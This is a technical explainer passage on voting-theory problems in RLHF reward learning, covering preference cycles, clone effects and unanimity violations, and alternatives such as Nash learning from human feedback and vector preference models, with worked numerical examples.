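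As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest score, unless there is a tie. Liu and colleagues note that this happens whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. When there is none, a von Neumann winner would instead divide the probability among several responses.

Policy training also magnifies sampling error. In the symmetric cycle, all the true scores are equal, so training should leave the starting proportions unchanged. But with 100 independent comparisons per pair, chance typically creates a gap of about 0.15 between any two fitted scores. At β = 0.05, that gap multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by more than 20. Repeating the procedure with new annotators from the same population could easily produce a chatbot that most often gives a different response.

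A second round of data collection can also change the winner. Suppose a developer uses the policy from the bottom row of the table to generate responses for new comparisons. Almost every opponent is now A, so C has the highest Borda score. If the developer fits a new reward model to these comparisons and trains the starting model on it, the new policy produces C almost every time. B wins the next round, and A wins the one after that.

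This rotation depends on annotators seeing enough of the rare responses to judge them, and keeping the old comparisons would dampen it. But the example shows that collecting more data from the latest model doesn't necessarily bring the process closer to a stable answer.

### Taking a majority vote first

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects ask several annotators about each pair, keep only the majority verdict, and treat the minority votes as noise. Discarding those votes changes the voting rule that the reward model follows. The proof still applies, but every p(i,j) is now either 1 or 0, so a response's total win rate becomes its Copeland score, the number of opponents it beats by majority.

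Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this method Copeland RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They recommend it because, unlike the usual method, it ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. It also reproduces the full majority ranking if there is one. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so the reward model now puts blue first.

The three responses the five annotators compared tie under Copeland, so their fitted scores are equal and training doesn't change how often the starting model gives each one. The model doesn't reverse any majority, but it also doesn't learn that B is the least popular response on average.

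This equivalence requires the panel's majority to match the population's. If 60% of a large population prefers C to A, a panel of three randomly chosen annotators will favour A 35% of the time. Suppose the five annotators' preferences represent a large population, and a developer asks a new panel of three about each pair on many similar prompts. The panels will favour A over B about 90% of the time, B over C 65% and C over A 65%. A reward model trained on all these verdicts still puts A first, because they amount to a Borda count with majorities somewhat larger than the population's. The result approaches Copeland only as the panels get larger. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more annotators and much more data.

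### A defence based on single labels

Xiao and colleagues also defend ordinary RLHF. They argue that it works so well in practice, even though it can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. A second label would double the cost. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt. Different annotators can judge different pairs, and the labels can form a cycle.

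With one label per pair, every observed win rate is 1 or 0, just as it is after a majority vote. The Borda and Copeland scores therefore give the same ranking. If one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model ranks it first. If the labels form a complete ranking, the model reproduces that ranking. If three labels form a cycle, the three responses get equal scores.

The mathematics is sound as a statement about rankings, but in this theorem a "majority" is a majority of the labels collected for a pair, and there is only one. It may differ from the majority of the population. Take the colour example again, and suppose a different randomly chosen person judges each pair. Blue beats red with probability 0.6 and beats green with probability 0.6, while everyone prefers red to green. The possible results are:

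| Result of the three labels | Probability | Colour ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue |
| Red beats blue and green | 40% | Red |
| Blue beats red, red beats green, green beats blue | 24% | None (all tie) |

The reward model satisfies the theorem in every row, but it ranks the population's Condorcet winner first only 36% of the time, less often than it ranks red first.

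With one label per pair from the original five annotators, A wins 32% of the time, C 24% and B 12%. In the remaining 32%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. The ranking therefore depends largely on which annotator judged which pair.

If one person judges all the pairs, the comparisons are more consistent but no more representative. Xiao and colleagues cite the procedure for InstructGPT, in which each annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Nine responses produce 36 comparisons. If these come from one person's ranking, a model flexible enough to fit them all will reproduce that ranking, and agreeing with the majority on that prompt will only mean agreeing with one annotator.

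The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but a real reward model has to generalise, so it learns from many similar prompts at once. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a response of type A, one of type B and one of type C, and a different annotator from the population judges each pair. No prompt has more than one label for any pair, so Xiao and colleagues' assumption holds. But across the prompts, A beats B about 800 times, B beats C about 600 times and C beats A about 600 times. If the model gives all responses of the same type the same score, it will fit these overall frequencies and score A highest, at about 0.27, as before.

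The two theorems therefore describe opposite extremes. A model that memorises the labels for each prompt follows the single verdicts, while a model that generalises perfectly across similar prompts follows the population's Borda scores. Developers want a reward model to generalise because the policy will write responses that no annotator has seen, but the single-label defence applies less as the model generalises better.

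Single labels also make it harder to interpret the size of the scores. When one response wins all its comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss has no finite minimum, a possibility that *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) also notes for Zermelo's method. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. If the developer adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the total loss, A's score is about 1.8 higher than B's when λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 higher when λ = 0.01. The labels determine the order of the scores, but the size of the gap depends on the penalty or, without one, on when training stops. Since the policy depends exponentially on the gap, a theorem about rankings leaves much of the chatbot's behaviour undetermined.

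Finally, the theorem requires a label for every pair. Datasets with only two responses per prompt meet this requirement automatically, but the theorem then guarantees only that the winning response gets the higher score. With more responses, some pairs may be missing or appear more often than others. Ritesh Noothigattu and two co-authors showed in 2020 that uneven numbers of comparisons can make the fit contradict a majority ranking, a result that Xiao and colleagues cite. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of standard RLHF under single labels "largely incidental" because it results from limited budgets, and they warn that this behaviour may disappear if developers start collecting several labels per pair.

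## Which other voting paradoxes does reward learning inherit?

Reward learning can fail even when the comparisons contain no cycle. Adding near copies of one response can change which response scores highest. A reward model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. Comparisons alone also don't show how strongly each annotator prefers one response to another. Researchers have proved that all three failures are possible, but there is far less evidence about how often they affect trained models.

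### Why copies of A help C

The fitted scores follow the Borda count, which puts A first for the five annotators. Suppose the dataset also contains three copies of A, every pair still appears equally often, and annotators choose at random between two versions of A. The Borda scores are now:

- C: (4 × 0.6 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.56
- A: (3 × 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.54
- B: (4 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.28

C moves ahead because it now beats four opponents 60% of the time, while each version of A mostly ties with the others. With only two copies, A and C both score 0.55.

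Each version of A gets a fitted score about 0.07 below C's. Suppose the starting model still writes A a third of the time, split among the four versions. With β = 0.05, the trained policy wrote A 99.6% of the time before the copies were added. It now writes A 20% of the time and C 80%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Adding copies of an option can change the winner even without a cycle. In the colour example, red has the best Borda score although most people like blue best. Adding three copies of red lowers red's score from 0.70 to 0.58, while blue stays at 0.60 and now has the best score.

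Language models often produce near copies. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers and styles, so the same answer appears with different wording, order or length. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The number of versions of each answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, which has little to do with what people want.

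### A loss that discounts near copies

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define when a method is robust to near copies. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should get almost the same score, and every existing score should change only slightly. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a small penalty for large scores, fails this test. The test assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population, so sampling error doesn't cause the failure.

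Their remedy gives each response a weight. Imagine every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. The weight w(i) is the share of the space that is closer to response i than to any other response in the dataset. The weighted loss is

sum over pairs of w(i) × w(j) × L(i,j) + (λ/2) × sum over i of w(i) × s(i)²

where L(i,j) is the usual average loss on the pair and λ sets the size of the penalty. If A, B and C each start with a third of the weight, exact copies of A divide A's third equally. Counting each response as tying with itself, A's weighted average win rate stays at 0.57 and C's at 0.50, however many copies there are.

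Near copies also share a weight, though not always equally. In one of the paper's examples, there are responses at three corners of a unit square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near copy slightly to its left cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight rises only to 0.42, and the other two weights barely change.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit passes their test if each annotator's preferences change gradually with distance. Whether this holds depends on how distance is measured. They suggest using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. But "take these tablets with alcohol" and "don't take these tablets with alcohol" may have similar embeddings, even though annotators would judge them very differently. A bizarre response could also get a large weight because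 no other response is near it. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the method replaces the problem of detecting duplicates with that of deciding when two responses count as close.

The weighted fit still ranks responses by a Borda score, with opponents drawn according to the weights, so it can rank a compromise response above the Condorcet winner and must break any cycles in the preferences.

The experimental evidence is a case study with one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions, with and without near copies added to the data. Under the standard loss, descriptions of romance scored highest on the original data, but descriptions of art scored highest once the copies were included. Under the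 weighted loss, the average scores hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues chose this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common harmful copies are in practice.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If every annotator prefers X to W, a reward model should give X the higher score, a requirement called unanimity or Pareto optimality. It holds when the model can give each response any score. Anyone who ranks W above a third response must also rank X above that response, so X has the higher Borda score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists both RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) as satisfying unanimity in this idealised setting.

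A real reward model calculates its scores from features of the responses, so changing one score usually changes others. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a linear model with the lowest possible Bradley–Terry loss can violate unanimity, and that the same is true for many other common losses.

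The example below uses different numbers but follows a four-response construction from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Each response has two features, accuracy and friendliness, both marked out of 100. Two annotators care only about accuracy and one cares only about friendliness. Each annotator judges every pair of responses.

| Response | Accuracy | Friendliness | Fitted score |
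|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| X | 11 | 71 | −0.03 |
| Y | 30 | 50 | 0.34 |
| Z | 100 | 10 | 0.85 |

All three annotators prefer X to W, because X is better on both features. On every other pair, the more accurate response wins by 2 to 1, so the majority ranking is Z, Y, X, W, with no cycle. But the fitted model subtracts about 0.006 points for each mark of accuracy and 0.022 for each mark of friendliness, so it predicts that X beats W 49% of the time, when the true figure is 100%.

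This happens because Y and Z both beat W by 2 to 1, although Y is only 20 marks more accurate than W and Z is 90 marks more accurate. A weight on accuracy large enough to put Y well ahead of W would put Z so far ahead that the one annotator who prefers W to Z would add heavily to the loss. The model can lower Z's score by penalising high totals, because Z has the highest total, with 110 marks against 80 for both W and Y. That penalty also puts X below W, because X has a total of 82.

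The linear model can represent a score based on accuracy alone, which would agree with the majority on all six pairs, including the unanimous one, but have a higher loss.

Taking a majority vote before fitting doesn't solve the problem. The paper that proved the original theorem also shows that, if the scores must be linear, any method that uses only the majority winner of each pair will violate unanimity for some set of annotators. It proposes a method that fills the ranking one place at a time in order of Copeland score, skipping any choice that would force a linear model to reverse a unanimous preference. This method satisfies unanimity if each annotator's own ranking fits some linear score.

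### Balancing the comparisons

Disagreement limits how large the scores can be, because a large gap is penalized heavily whenever some annotators prefer the lower-scoring response. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget. Within it, a comparison has more influence on the model's weights if the two responses have very different features or if comparisons of that kind appear often. X and W differ by only one mark on each feature, so their comparison has little influence even though everyone agrees about it. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a reversal is possible even with a single annotator if the size of the weights is explicitly limited.

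This suggests changing the data instead of the model. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow in feature space from one response to the other. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the arrows point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different priorities. If the lengths vary with direction, the fit can violate unanimity. Even with perfectly balanced data, it can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

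Developers can give every arrow the same length by rescaling the feature differences. In the four-response example, this alone puts X back above W. Balancing the arrows' directions is harder and may require new comparisons.

There is one direct measurement of these reversals. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which language models wrote statements for groups of people discussing a question. Five people ranked four statements for each question. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time, represented each of the 2,000 statements by 768 fixed features, and fitted linear scores in two ways:

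| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Linear program designed to avoid reversals | 0.4% | 1.7% |

About a quarter of the majorities were unanimous. The second row shows that linear scores could have respected nearly all the preferences, so the features explain few of the first method's reversals. But the researchers counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, and a linear model on fixed features is much simpler than the reward models used for chatbots. The 2.2% shows that the problem can occur with real human preferences, but it isn't an estimate for those larger models.

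Nasipuri and colleagues also report that the proof of the original theorem contains an incorrect value. Correcting it doesn't change the result.

### Do richer models and learned features help?

A more flexible model can fix any particular example. Here, a model that could score X and W independently of Y and Z would put X first. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that flexibility doesn't fix every case. They replace the weighted sum with a polynomial, which can also include terms such as accuracy squared or accuracy times friendliness. For any fixed degree, they construct responses and annotators for which the best fit still reverses a unanimous preference. Their construction needs 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

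They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. This layer computes new features from the original ones, and training adjusts those features along with the final score. The failure can therefore occur even when the model learns its features. The construction uses 27 responses for a hidden layer of width 2 and 1,683 for width 10.

For any fixed model size, these theorems construct a dataset on which the model fails. A larger model could handle that dataset but would fail on a different one. The constructions also place every response with great precision, which real data would be unlikely to match. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but they haven't proved it.

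Richer features can also expose cycles that no scores can fit. To measure this trade-off, Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable part of a reward model's loss into two terms:

avoidable loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from responses that the features can't distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from visible preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce.

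In the three-response example, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. Two yes-or-no features describe the responses: (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. Averaging over those two responses makes the preference 50% on every pair, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison. With both features, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is about 0.057, so the extra feature doesn't reduce the total loss.

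Dong and colleagues also study training that repeatedly updates the features, the scores and the mix of responses. Each round fits the reward model to the current responses and then makes high-scoring responses more common. Neither the embedding error nor the share of cycles is guaranteed to fall. The process can settle only when every response still in use has the same score, because otherwise the mix would keep changing.

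They describe such an endpoint as degenerate because the reward model no longer ranks anything, but the endpoint can still be a reasonable policy. For the five annotators, the von Neumann winner is one such endpoint, although the result doesn't show that training will reach it.

These findings concern cycles and don't show how often learned features lead to unanimity violations. Dong and colleagues' experiments on real preferences also used features from existing sentence encoders, so they don't show what happens when developers train an entire language model as a reward model.

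### How comparisons hide strength of preference

Suppose two annotators value responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and each always picks the response they value more.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second annotator | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A and B get one vote each, but B's average value is ten times A's. If the first annotator valued A at 1 and the second valued B at 0.1, the votes would be the same, but A's average value would be ten times B's. No method can distinguish these two cases using only the votes.

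Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who barely prefers A to B will choose B almost half the time, so repeated choices show how strong the preference is. But reward learning usually pools the annotators' choices, which hides this information. If two annotators each choose A 70% of the time, A's average advantage is 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If one chooses A 50% of the time and the other 90%, the pooled figure is still 70%, but the average advantage is 1.10. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with only two annotators and two responses, no method can reliably recover the average values from pooled comparisons, however many are collected.

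With three annotators, pooling can even favour the response with the lower average value. Suppose two annotators each choose A 75% of the time and the third chooses B 95% of the time. A wins 52% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward model scores it higher. But in log-odds, the first two annotators' preferences for A add up to 2.2, while the third's preference for B is 2.9, so B has the higher average value.

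### How much value can a method lose?

Distortion measures the cost of this missing information. For a given set of comparisons, one considers every way of assigning values between 0 and 1 that could have produced them. The distortion is the largest possible value of

average value of the best response / average value of the policy's responses

A distortion of 1 means the policy is certain to be optimal, while at a distortion of 5 it might deliver only a fifth of the available value.

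In 2025, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang derived bounds on distortion, which Halpern and colleagues set out in their survey. The bounds assume that every annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is η times its value to that annotator. A higher η means that annotators more reliably choose the response they value more. If an annotator values one response at 1 and another at 0, they pick the better one 88% of the time when η = 2 and make a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons when η = 10.

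To see why η matters, suppose η = 10 and 95.3% of annotators value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 4.7% value A at 0 and B at 1. The majority is nearly indifferent and chooses A 52.5% of the time, while the minority almost always chooses B. Overall, A wins 50.03% of the comparisons, so both Bradley–Terry reward learning and NLHF select it if there is no KL penalty, even though B's average value is about five times as high.

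The general bounds, for large η and ignoring smaller terms, are:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per annotator | At least η/2 |
| NLHF | At most η/2 |
| Bradley–Terry reward learning | At least η, and at most of order η² |

NLHF trains a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparison. By this measure, no method can do better. Bradley–Terry reward learning can be at least twice as bad, and its lower and upper bounds are far apart.

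The comparison assumes that all annotators have the same η, that everyone's values lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, and that the method has access to the exact probability that each response beats each other one. The bounds for Bradley–Terry reward learning also apply only when there are at least three responses and no KL penalty, whereas developers normally include one. The guarantee for NLHF also holds with a KL penalty, but relative to the best alternative policy that stays equally close to the starting model.

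These are also worst cases, so they don't show that NLHF would produce a more valuable chatbot on typical prompts. To measure the loss in a trained model, researchers would need to know how much people value the responses, which ordinary preference datasets don't record. Researchers could ask for ratings, but one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's.

Collecting slightly richer data can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per annotator, instead of one, are enough to recover the mix of views in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on the responses' features. Response times may also indicate how strong each preference is.

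## What can replace a single reward score?

Researchers have proposed two main alternatives to a single reward score. The first keeps the data in pairwise form. A model predicts which of two responses an annotator would prefer, and the goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats. The second tries to work out how annotators disagree before averaging their views, so that the policy can serve different groups. Both can represent a cycle. So far, their gains are clearest on cycles that researchers constructed, and are smaller and less consistent on ordinary preference data.

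### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that an annotator would prefer the first. Developers can build one by prompting a language model to pick the better response, then training it on human comparisons.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) then looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

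maximise over π the minimum over π′ of p(π, π′)

Here p(π, π′) is the probability that a response from π beats a response from π′, averaged over prompts. The solution is the von Neumann winner, so for the five annotators the policy outputs A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%.

In practice, developers also want the policy to stay close to the starting model, where the preference model is most reliable. The regularised objective therefore charges both players for moving away from it:

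p(π, π′) − β × KL(π, starting model) + β × KL(π′, starting model)

This game always has exactly one equilibrium. In it, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(q/β) and rescaled, where q is the response's chance of beating the policy itself. RLHF's solution has the same form, but with a fixed reward in place of q. If the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium for the five annotators is:

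| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 17% | 44% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 18% | 60% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 20% | 20% | 60% |

A policy trained by RLHF with a small β would output A almost every time. NLHF prevents this, because C becomes more likely to beat the policy as the policy outputs A more often.

Exact copies still do no harm. If the starting model splits A's third among identical versions, together they keep the share A had. The mix of pairs in the data also matters less than it does for a reward model. Munos and colleagues point out that the correct prediction for A against C is 40% however often that pair appears in the data, whereas the best reward scores change with the mix. But this holds only for a perfect model with unlimited data. If nobody has compared A with C, a preference model has to estimate the result from other comparisons.

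Errors in the preference model can greatly change what the policy writes. Suppose the model estimates that C beats A 49% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. A then appears to be a Condorcet winner, and without a KL penalty the policy will always write it. Errors of this size are hard to rule out because, as Halpern and colleagues note, any preference model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people outside the sample of annotators.

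### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues propose a training algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. It begins with the starting model as its policy and repeats these steps.

1. **Build an opponent.** The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. For each response, the algorithm multiplies (current probability)^(1 − ηβ) by (starting probability)^(ηβ), then rescales. The step size η controls how far each update moves.
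2. **Find each response's win rate.** The preference model estimates how often each response beats the opponent.
3. **Update the policy.** The new probability of a response is its probability under the opponent times e^(η × win rate), rescaled.
4. **Reduce the step size.** After t updates, η is 2 / (β(t + 2)).

For the five annotators with β = 0.1, the first opponent writes A, B and C equally often. Against this opponent, A wins 57% of its comparisons, B 43% and C 50%, so the first update gives A 56%, B 15% and C 29%. This step follows the Borda count, as RLHF does. But the next opponent writes A more often, which raises C's win rate and lowers B's. The shares are 52%, 14% and 34% after the second update, and 49%, 13% and 38% after the third. The shares continue towards the equilibrium of 39%, 17% and 44%.

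The KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas most earlier methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. To use that average, a developer would have to store all of them.

A language model has too many possible responses to update one by one, so the practical version draws one response from the policy and one from the blended opponent. It then rewards the policy based on the preference model's comparison of the two responses, minus a KL penalty. This takes more compute than ordinary RLHF because drawing from the blended opponent requires running two models.

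In a 2024 experiment, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. Each policy trained against a mix of itself and the starting model, and the researchers varied the starting model's weight in that mix. With a weight of 12.5%, Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. A policy trained only against itself won 49% of the time, and one trained only against the starting model won 15%. The researchers say these results don't show that NLHF is better than RLHF, partly because the two methods relied on different learned models of preference.

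### Self-play and extragradient training

Sparring, a bandit method, trains two copies of a learner against each other. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Gokul Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only one copy. Because the game is symmetric, a single policy can play both sides. The policy generates several attempts at a task, and a preference model compares them. Each attempt's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This reward changes as the policy changes, unlike a reward model's score.

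Pásztor and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet explored how well SPO works at the scale of language models. But developers do use several methods based on the same idea to train language models. The best known is SPPO, which also stands for Self-Play Preference Optimization. It samples several responses to each prompt and multiplies each response's probability by e^(η × its win rate against the current policy).

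Self-play, like sparring, guarantees only that the average policy converges. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) address this in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* by looking one step ahead in each two-part update.

1. The algorithm takes a trial step, using each response's win rate against the current policy.
2. It returns to where it started and takes the real step, this time using win rates against the trial policy.

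In a cycle, the best reply to the current policy is out of date once the policy has moved. The second part corrects for this by replying to a prediction of the next policy. This requires twice as many policy evaluations for each update.

With exact win rates, the bound on the distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ at every update. This is much faster in the long run than Nash-MD's 1/T rate, and the bound also applies to the latest policy. Random errors in the win rates don't slow the approach, but they leave some distance that never disappears. However, the guarantee requires η to be at most 1 / (β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With β = 0.1 and three responses, the bound halves every 49 updates. With 1,000 responses, halving takes about 13,900 updates. A language model has far more possible responses than that, so the theorem is little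 help in predicting how quickly its training will converge.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset. After up to ten passes through the data, the best extragradient policy beat the starting model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the best Nash-MD policy. In direct comparisons, the best Nash-MD policy lost to the extragradient policies 53% to 56% of the time. The preference model that guided the training was also used to score these tests, and the experiment had no RLHF baseline. The results therefore compare methods of solving the game but don't show whether people would like the resulting chatbot better.

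### Vectors instead of scores

A preference model that reads two responses together has to run once for every pair. Ten responses make 45 pairs, or 90 if the model checks both orders to cancel position bias. The General Preference Model, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reads each response once and gives it a vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that i beats j are

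x(i) × y(j) − y(i) × x(j)

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always sum to one. These vectors reproduce the five annotators' preferences:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 1.39)
- C = (−0.29, −0.41)

The log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 0.40 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, or win rates of 80%, 60% and 60%. On a graph, each response is an arrow from the origin, and response i beats response j if the anticlockwise turn from i to j is less than half a circle. A cycle is possible because the arrows can be spread around the full circle.

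If y is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to x(i) − x(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Longer vectors add more terms of the same kind, and with enough terms the model can represent any preference matrix that has no probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cyclic preferences they constructed from UltraFeedback's separate quality ratings. It predicted every comparison correctly in all four datasets. A Bradley–Terry reward model was right between 50% and 63% of the time, and no ranking could have scored above 67%.

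The General Preference Model and a Bradley–Terry model were also trained on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to pick the better of two responses. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the General Preference Model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. The General Preference Model's scores are the best from four vector lengths. RewardBench compares only two responses for each prompt, so it can't contain a cycle within a prompt, and the higher scores don't show that the model captured cyclic preferences.

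The effect on a trained chatbot was mixed. Zhang and colleagues used each kind of model to train Llama 3 8B with SPPO and measured the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a reference chatbot. With the smaller General Preference Model, the win rate after three rounds was 45.6%, compared with 42.1% for Bradley–Terry, but the answers were 17% longer. After correcting for length, the General Preference Model had the lower win rate, 36.1% compared with 40.0%.

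### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A vector model has trouble when one response is clearly better than several others that form a cycle. If each response gets only two numbers, the model can't represent this at all. Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow, and one response can beat all the others only if their arrows lie within the same half circle, but arrows in a cycle point all the way round. Longer vectors help, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed length, some cycle is complicated enough to cause the same failure.

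Their model therefore adds a score to the vectors:

log-odds of i over j = [r(i) − r(j)] + [cyclic term from the vectors]

For the five annotators, the scores are 0.33 for A, 0 for C and −0.33 for B. The cyclic term adds 0.73 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The log-odds of A over B are therefore 0.66 + 0.73 = 1.39, a probability of 80%. For B over C, they are −0.33 + 0.73 = 0.40, or 60%. Three arrows of equal length, spaced 120 degrees apart, can produce the cyclic term. A fourth response that beats all the others needs only a high score.

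Huang and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats all three. The models' accuracy first rose to about 75%, because they had learned the three pairs that include the best response but were still guessing on the other three. It then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model passed the first stage faster than the General Preference Model and finished with higher accuracy.

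The differences were much smaller on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the best result for each type of model on natural and constructed data.

| Test | Data | Bradley–Terry | Vectors | Score plus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cyclic datasets | Constructed | 50.0–62.9% | 100% | – |
| RewardBench, 2B model | Natural | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
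| RewardBench, 8B model | Natural | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, 2B model | Natural | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, 8B model | Natural | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The large advantage of vectors with the 2B model nearly disappeared on the newer benchmark. Huang and colleagues highlight the combined model's lead on questions with several equally good answers, where the 8B version scored 74.5% and Bradley–Terry 73.5%. Judging by the scores, this category has 102 questions, so the lead would be one question.

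The two parts also aren't fully separate. In theory, the vectors should average to zero, so that they carry no information about which responses are better overall. In one trained model, vectors of length 1 averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part contributed to the overall ranking.

Huang and colleagues then used the model to train a chatbot, introducing the cyclic part gradually. In round t, they multiplied the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. With the 2B preference model, the chatbot won 46.8% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, after three rounds. Chatbots trained with SPPO won 40.9% using Bradley–Terry and 42.1% using vectors alone. But the cyclic part had no weight in the first round and only 42% of its normal weight in the third, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to modeling cycles.

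### Answering first, then revising

NLHF can give different answers to the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable when consistency matters. They propose Stackelberg learning from human feedback, in which a Leader writes a response and a Follower sees it and tries to write one that annotators will prefer. The Leader tries to lose by as little as possible. Without a KL penalty, neither player has to randomise.

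For the five annotators, the Follower responds to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The Leader's worst-case win rate is 40% if it writes A or C and 20% if it writes B, so it should avoid B, and A and C are equally good. A small change in the annotators' preferences would break the tie and give a single, consistent first answer.

Consistency doesn't remove the cycle, so the Follower's answers go around it if the Follower keeps revising. Pásztor and colleagues see this as useful for a person who can reject an answer and ask for another. In the symmetric cycle, that person sees their favourite within two attempts 67% of the time, and always within three. With independent draws from the NLHF policy, the figures are 56% within two attempts and 70% within three. Much of this advantage comes from not repeating answers, and a developer could also instruct an NLHF policy to avoid repeats.

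A single language model can play both roles. It acts as the Follower when given the first response and the instruction "Improve the previous answer!"

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each quality and treated the five models as voters. Among 20 responses to each prompt, the votes contained a cycle for 57% of the prompts. This figure does not estimate how often people's preferences form cycles, because the voters were models, each trained on a single quality, and they predicted the human ratings correctly only 59% to 78% of the time.

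They then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The win rates against Nash-MD, according to the same five voters, were:

| Model size | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 50% | 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 38% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 49% |

The Follower's advantage over Nash-MD disappeared as the models grew, even though only the Follower had a draft to work from. More training might help, because the largest Leader was still improving when its run ended. The smallest Leader beat an RLHF baseline 61% of the time, but that baseline had collapsed into repeating a generic refusal to discuss politics. Such collapse is a danger of maximising one score, but it also made the baseline easy to beat.

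For a more general task, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with feedback from a larger AI judge. The Follower's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the Leader and 33.4% for a model that other developers had trained with DPO from the same starting point. The DPO model followed precise instructions more accurately, scoring 75% compared with the Follower's 62%.

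### Modelling the disagreement first

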